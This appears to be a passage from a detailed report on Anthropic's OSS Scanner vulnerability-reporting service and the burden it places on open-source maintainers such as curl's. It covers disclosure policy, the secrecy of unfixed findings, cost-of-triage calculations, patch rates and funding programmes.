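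I think the rule is right for most reports and wrong for some. Once a maintainer has reproduced a flaw and agreed that it is a vulnerability, the claim has been checked, and the fairness argument is much weaker. Anthropic could start the clock then instead of waiting for its own reviewers, but this would give maintainers a reason not to confirm anything. Anthropic could instead send its reviewers first to serious reports that nobody has acknowledged after a few weeks. That would cover the case where Ines is ill without penalising her for answering.

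### How much secrecy a report needs

Maintainers normally keep a vulnerability report private until a fix is ready, but Stenberg filed all 45 reports as public GitHub issues, under a new curl policy of handling minor vulnerabilities in the open. Each issue started with the label "ASSESS", which the team replaced with a severity level once somebody had examined the report properly. In the meantime, anyone could comment or propose a fix.

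Descriptions of possible flaws were therefore public before curl's maintainers had decided whether the flaws were real, and some of the real ones were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. Publishing this early would be reckless for an OpenSSL flaw that might let a stranger run code, but it was sensible for curl's bundle because the scanner had rated nothing in it above medium and tends to overstate severity. Publication also attracts help that a private report can't.

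Stenberg adds that if curl hadn't asked for the scan, someone else would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. If he is right, a project gains very little by keeping low-severity reports secret. The risk is that the scanner will rate a serious flaw as low-severity, and a project that publishes such reports openly will disclose it before anyone notices the mistake.

### The store of unfixed flaws

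Anthropic must be more careful with its own records because they cover so many projects. The flaws it had disclosed by 2 November were spread across 680 projects, and 4,458 of those flaws had no known patch. The records also include every flaw the company had found but not yet reported.

The most valuable part of this store for a thief is probably the backlog of confirmed but unreported findings. An attacker who scans the same projects with a model has to work out which candidate vulnerabilities are real. Anthropic's reviewers have already done that work for the backlog, and in many cases the maintainers don't yet know about the vulnerabilities. A thief could attack the most widely used software first, before anyone had started on a patch.

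Anthropic's public ledger shows only hashes of the sealed findings. Anthropic also leaves out a finding's CVE or GHSA number until the disclosure window has closed and the public record is out, presumably because the number could identify the project. Neither of these visible precautions protects the full write-ups, which Anthropic has to keep in readable form for reviewers.

The outside firms checking the findings and every maintainer who receives a report also have copies of the write-ups. OSS Scanner sends copies sooner, to maintainers' inboxes that Anthropic doesn't control. But each inbox holds only one project's flaws, while a break-in at Anthropic could expose those of hundreds of projects.

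The store would be less dangerous if it were smaller, whatever security Anthropic uses. A stolen finding loses much of its value once users have installed a patch, so faster reporting also reduces the danger, provided somebody acts on the reports. Under the present rule, an unreviewed report can stay in the store indefinitely if its maintainer ignores it.

### Who gets the credit

Security researchers often work for little or no money, and public credit for finding a flaw helps them build a career. Claude doesn't need the credit, but the people who work with it might. Anthropic's record of the OpenSSL flaw credits Claude, not the Calif researcher whom SecurityWeek credited.

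An OSS Scanner report has no human finder, so there is less to dispute over credit. A dispute could still arise if an independent researcher found the Quillcal overflow in March while the scanner's January report sat unread. Ines could reasonably credit both, since the scanner found the flaw first and the researcher got it fixed.

Credit also matters for judging the service. VulnCheck complained in June that the CVE attribution in Anthropic's ledger was incomplete, and such gaps make it harder to count how many findings became recognised vulnerabilities. curl avoided this problem by keeping Anthropic's identifiers in its public issues, so anyone can look up what happened to each report. If other projects fix the scanner's findings without saying where they came from, outsiders won't be able to see its successes.

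### What maintainers should check in the terms

Anthropic warns in its agreement that reports may be mistaken and patches faulty, which leaves the maintainer to check them. If Ines had merged the patch that rejects long time-zone names, her users would have blamed Quillcal for the missing invitations. Suppliers of free software services usually limit their liability tightly, so a project should assume it will bear the cost of a bad patch itself.

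Before enrolling, maintainers may also want to ask whether Anthropic can train models on their exchanges with OSS Scanner, and how to opt out. Anthropic's consumer terms let the company train on what users type and what the models produce, unless the user opts out. If those terms cover OSS Scanner, the reports and any private replies about them are more sensitive than the source code, which is already public, until the flaw is fixed. Someone using Claude in a browser can opt out in the account settings, but a maintainer who deals with the scanner through GitHub and email may not have an obvious way to do so.

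In the same consumer terms, Anthropic forbids people to use its services or the resulting material "to obtain unauthorized access to any system or information". The ban gives Anthropic grounds to cut off a dishonest maintainer, but it won't deter a thief who never agreed to the terms.

The law can also impose deadlines. The vulnerability reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, a date TNW (2026) described as significant for European maintainers. Where those duties apply to a project, they hold even though Anthropic sets no deadline of its own.

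## What the fast track asks of maintainers

On the reviewed route, Anthropic pays security firms to check whether a suspected flaw is real. With OSS Scanner, maintainers check this themselves, usually unpaid, and then write the fix too. The added checking is the main objection to the service. How much it matters depends on how often the reports are right and whether the project has anyone free to act on them.

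### Who does the checking

Cornelißen argues that OSS Scanner shifts Anthropic's bottleneck rather than removing it, because maintainers now have to check the findings as well as write the fixes. He adds that Anthropic's agreement caps the company's total liability at $1,000.

Checking findings can also cost far more than producing them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a company's 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 in model fees and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them would cost $128,000 at half an hour of an engineer's time each, about 400 times as much as the scan. OSS Scanner's agents drop some weak findings before the email goes out, and a Mythos scan may cost much more than $315, so the ratio should be lower. But the scan Anthropic provides for free probably still costs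 less than the checking left to maintainers.

The fast track is optional. According to Johnson, some organisations had asked for everything the models had found. A project that prefers checked reports can stay on the reviewed route and be no worse off than before.

Maintainers have less choice once the reports arrive. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says people often advise him to disregard reports made with AI. He replies that many describe real problems, and that ignoring a real vulnerability leaves curl's users exposed however it was found. Some of curl's developers also sell support that includes secure releases, so their contracts require them to fix flaws. One maintainer can enrol a whole team, so some of the people checking reports may not have chosen to take part.

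A reproducer makes checking faster, and Cornelißen accepts that a project with its own security team can quickly check a finding that comes with a working exploit. It takes longer to decide whether the bug matters, and the reproducer often can't show that.

The best reply may be that much of this work would have arrived anyway. Stenberg thinks other people would have reported curl's flaws if Anthropic hadn't. Before its August scans, the Apache Software Foundation likewise expected AI-generated reports to keep coming whatever it did, so it preferred to run the scans itself, on terms its projects had agreed to. For curl, one bundle in a consistent format was probably easier to handle than dozens of overlapping reports from strangers. This reply is weaker for an obscure library that few other people are scanning.

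### What it costs to confirm a flaw

Suppose checking one report takes t hours and a share p of the reports is valid. A maintainer then has to check 1/p reports on average to find a valid one, which takes t/p hours.

In 2025 p was very low at curl. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that by early July about 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were "AI slop". He later gave the example of a slop report that named a function that didn't exist and described a crash that never happened.

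Three or four people worked on each submission, usually for about half an hour each but sometimes for as long as three hours. Their combined time, t, was therefore between 1.5 and 12 hours. The table uses 3.5 hours, which corresponds to three or four people spending about an hour each.

| Reports | Share valid (p) | Reports checked per valid one | Hours per valid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports to curl, first half of 2025, counting vulnerabilities | 5% | 20 | 70 |
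| All reports to curl, spring 2026, counting vulnerabilities | about 15.5% | 6.5 | 23 |
| OSS Scanner's bundle for curl, counting vulnerabilities | 11% | 9 | 32 |
| OSS Scanner's bundle for curl, counting any real problem | 91% | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic's test before launch, serious findings only | 88% | 1.1 | 4.0 |

Raising the share of valid reports from 5% to 88% cuts the time needed per valid finding from 70 hours to four. The reduction is nearly 18-fold for any value of t, the time spent on each report, as long as t is the same at both rates.

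This comparison overstates OSS Scanner's advantage because the 88% comes from a test of serious findings, while the 5% covers every report sent to curl. It is fairer to compare figures from curl alone, where the time spent per confirmed vulnerability fell by a little over half, from 70 hours to 32.

The bundle looks much better if ordinary bugs count as valid. They aren't sharply distinct from vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that "just a bug" includes problems whose security risk is too small for curl's lowest severity level. The team still fixed most of these bugs, so the time it spent on them wasn't wasted.

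The formula also treats t as fixed, but good reports can take longer to check than bad ones. A maintainer can reject an invented flaw after noticing that the function doesn't exist, but has to understand a plausible one. In his October slides, Stenberg gives "hours to days per issue" for assessment and says that higher-quality reports take more time. If t had risen to eight hours, each vulnerability in curl's bundle would have taken 72 hours to confirm, slightly more than in 2025.

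Curl's maintainers probably spent less than eight hours per report on this bundle. At eight hours each, the 45 reports would have taken 360 hours, and the maintainers reached their verdicts in less than two weeks. In 2025 the security team had seven members, and Stenberg said his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl.

### When most reports are right

Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, on 1 February 2026 because of the low-quality reports it attracted. When curl returned to the reporting site HackerOne in March, those reports had largely disappeared, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Around 15–16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities, and many more described real bugs, but reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including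 Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

The better reports didn't make Stenberg's job easier. In May, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that curl received more than one report a day and that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours. In July, the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, which Stenberg called the "curl summer of bliss" (*Tag Archives*). By late October, he was counting about ten new reports a day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*).

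A simple calculation shows why accuracy doesn't solve the problem. At 3.5 hours each, 100 reports take 350 hours to check, however many are valid. Suppose each valid one then takes five more hours to fix, test and publish. (The five hours are a guess. Stenberg says the fix itself is usually quick, but the work around it can take longer.)

| Per 100 reports | 5% valid | 88% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent checking | 350 | 350 |
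| Hours spent fixing | 25 | 440 |
| Total hours | 375 | 790 |
| Total hours per flaw fixed | 75 | 9 |
| Hours saved by removing every invalid report in advance | 332.5 | 42 |

Maintainers use their time much more productively when 88% of the reports are valid, but their total work more than doubles. A reviewer who removed every invalid report in advance would save them 89% of the work in the first case but only 5% in the second, where 88% are valid. Most of the remaining work comes from real flaws, which someone has to understand and repair no matter who checks the reports first.

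Human review could save a project like curl much more than 5%. A reviewer who shared the maintainers' idea of a vulnerability could have moved 36 of the 45 reports to the ordinary bug list, where they wouldn't be urgent, and dropped four that didn't describe real problems. Having reviewers do the triage therefore matters most when a scanner finds bugs well but judges them poorly, as this one did with curl.

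Maintainers can't easily reduce the number of reports by ignoring minor flaws either. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that curl considered dismissing all low-severity reports. It decided against this because the CVE system has an appeals process, so somebody else would assign CVE numbers to the genuine ones and curl would have to deal with them anyway. Fixes also lead to new reports, because as soon as curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, researchers give them to AI models to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code or gaps in the fixes.

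curl handles minor flaws in public partly to share this work among more people. Stenberg admits that each report still needs as much work as before. OSS Scanner's terms may also make the approach difficult to copy. According to Cornelißen, the agreement requires maintainers to keep reports secret until they have fixed the flaw, yet curl published its 45 reports while some of the flaws were unfixed. Anthropic may have agreed to this or simply not objected. Other maintainers should ask before they do the same.

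### What has happened to the reports so far

By 2 November 2026, maintainers had responded to 3,635 (71%) of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported through all its routes. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 (12%).

The first figure is weak evidence that maintainers agreed with the reports, because Anthropic counts a finding as acknowledged once the maintainer has responded. A promise to look at it in January counts, and a rejection presumably does too. Some patched findings aren't counted as acknowledged, because some maintainers release a fix without replying.

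The patch count lags because most of the 5,087 reports were less than six months old (Anthropic had sent only 1,596 by 22 May) and many maintainers had other reports to deal with first.

The 12% may also be too low. Anthropic can miss a fix if the maintainer doesn't mention the report, and it doesn't count flaws that a project had already patched when the report arrived. Anthropic says the patched total counts released fixes, so a finished fix waiting for the next version may not appear yet. The rate also wouldn't reach 100% even if maintainers handled every report diligently, because they will find no bug in some cases and decide in others that the problem isn't worth fixing.

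Still, recent reports can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 629 patches were for findings reported by 22 May, they would cover 39% of that group after more than five months. Some of those findings may have been duplicates that Anthropic later stopped counting. If a third of the direct reports were duplicates, the share would rise to about 52%. So unless Anthropic has missed a lot of patches, roughly half or more of the findings it reported by late May were still unpatched in November, long after the normal 90 days.

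These figures reflect maintainers' capacity more than OSS Scanner itself, which was less than a month old at the time of the count. curl received its bundle three days later, and its maintainers dealt with 73% of the real problems in under two weeks. That is a very good result, but curl's team is unusually active, and Stenberg says it worked "fiercely" to reach its verdicts.

### Who gains from the fast track

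Signing up clearly has a downside for projects that can't keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Anthropic says on its service page that there is "little downside" for an eligible project, but it also acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and says it built the service for those that can keep up.

Suppose Ines and her co-maintainer together have six hours a week for Quillcal, and their first bundle contains 20 reports. If each takes two hours to check, they need 40 hours. If 18 are real and take three hours each to fix, they need another 54. The 94 hours would take up all their Quillcal time for almost 16 weeks, and a second bundle could arrive before they finish unless they paused the scans.

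Cornelißen therefore objects that the service helps those who need help least. His example is a library that two people maintain in the evenings and that many other projects depend on. If they don't enrol, they wait for Anthropic's reviewers, while a better-staffed project gets its findings straight away. Attackers have no reason to prefer the better-staffed project and may well prefer the library.

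This is a serious problem, but sending Ines more unchecked reports wouldn't solve it. She needs a short list of confirmed flaws, which is roughly what the reviewed route is meant to provide. The firms also start with the findings that look most serious, so a dangerous flaw in Quillcal shouldn't have to wait behind every minor one in a larger project.

Small projects could also benefit, because the security firms should have more time for their findings if large projects check their own. There was no sign of this in October, when the firms' reviews slowed sharply. Anthropic could make the benefit more likely by promising to give small, widely used projects the time it saves.

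The division between projects that can and can't keep up is also less clear than Anthropic's advice suggests. On 20 October, Stenberg wrote that curl's key maintainers all felt strained and overloaded. About a week later, curl applied to join OSS Scanner. Its maintainers wanted to know about the flaws and had the skill to deal with them, but they had little time to spare.

### Credits and people

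Anthropic announced a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund in August, about seven weeks before it launched OSS Scanner. The fund gives organisations that help open-source maintainers credits for using Anthropic's Claude models. Recipients can use the credits to patch known flaws in widely used projects, to automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy, or to protect software against whole classes of attack.

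The third use could eventually help maintainers the most. Patching one overflow leaves any others in the code for later scans to find. If someone rewrote Quillcal in a programming language that checks the size of every buffer, a long time-zone name could no longer overflow one, and Ines would stop getting overflow reports.

Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants, so a two-person project is more likely to benefit through a foundation than to receive credits itself. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that "credits are not maintainers" and that model usage helps projects that already have people to run the model.

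Maintainers could use credits to have a model do some of that labour, such as merging duplicate reports, shortening the long explanations that annoy Stenberg, and writing tests for a patch. Johnson reports that Anthropic's long-term goal is to automate most triage and patching. For now, a maintainer has to decide whether the model's work is right, and often has to write the fix, as curl's maintainer did.

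Anthropic has also given $4 million in cash directly to open-source security organisations through Project Glasswing, about a ninth of the value of the new fund's credits. Contrast Security's example implies a wage of about $72 an hour. At that rate, ten hours' work on each of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would cost about $3.2 million. That is a small sum for Anthropic, but hired engineers would need time to learn the code, and maintainers would still have to approve their patches.

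curl's work with AISLE, the security group that also found flaws in OpenSSL, is a good example of what outside engineers can add. Over about a year they used AI tools to find vulnerabilities that led to 35 CVEs, according to Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*. They also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg reports "nothing but positive experiences" and gives some of the credit to the skilled people behind the tools. A month later he was wondering whether to stay in OSS Scanner. One bundle isn't a fair match for a year's work by several engineers, but it's easy to see why a maintainer would prefer reports from people who also help with the repairs.

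GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, have tried doing more of the checking before they contact maintainers. Their pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). That is about 16 or 17 reports per project, compared with the 68 findings curl received in one email. This approach is kinder to maintainers but difficult to expand. Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects and has too few people to check findings.

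A foundation can share some of this work among its projects. Before Apache's scans, 75 of its project committees prepared threat models covering more than 180 repositories, and its security team reviewed each model. This preparation cut the cost of scanning by about a fifth. Apache also ranks reports by how people use the software, so that volunteers don't spend time on "high" flaws in code that nobody reaches. Quillcal doesn't belong to a foundation, so Ines would have to write the threat model and rank the reports herself before starting on the fixes.
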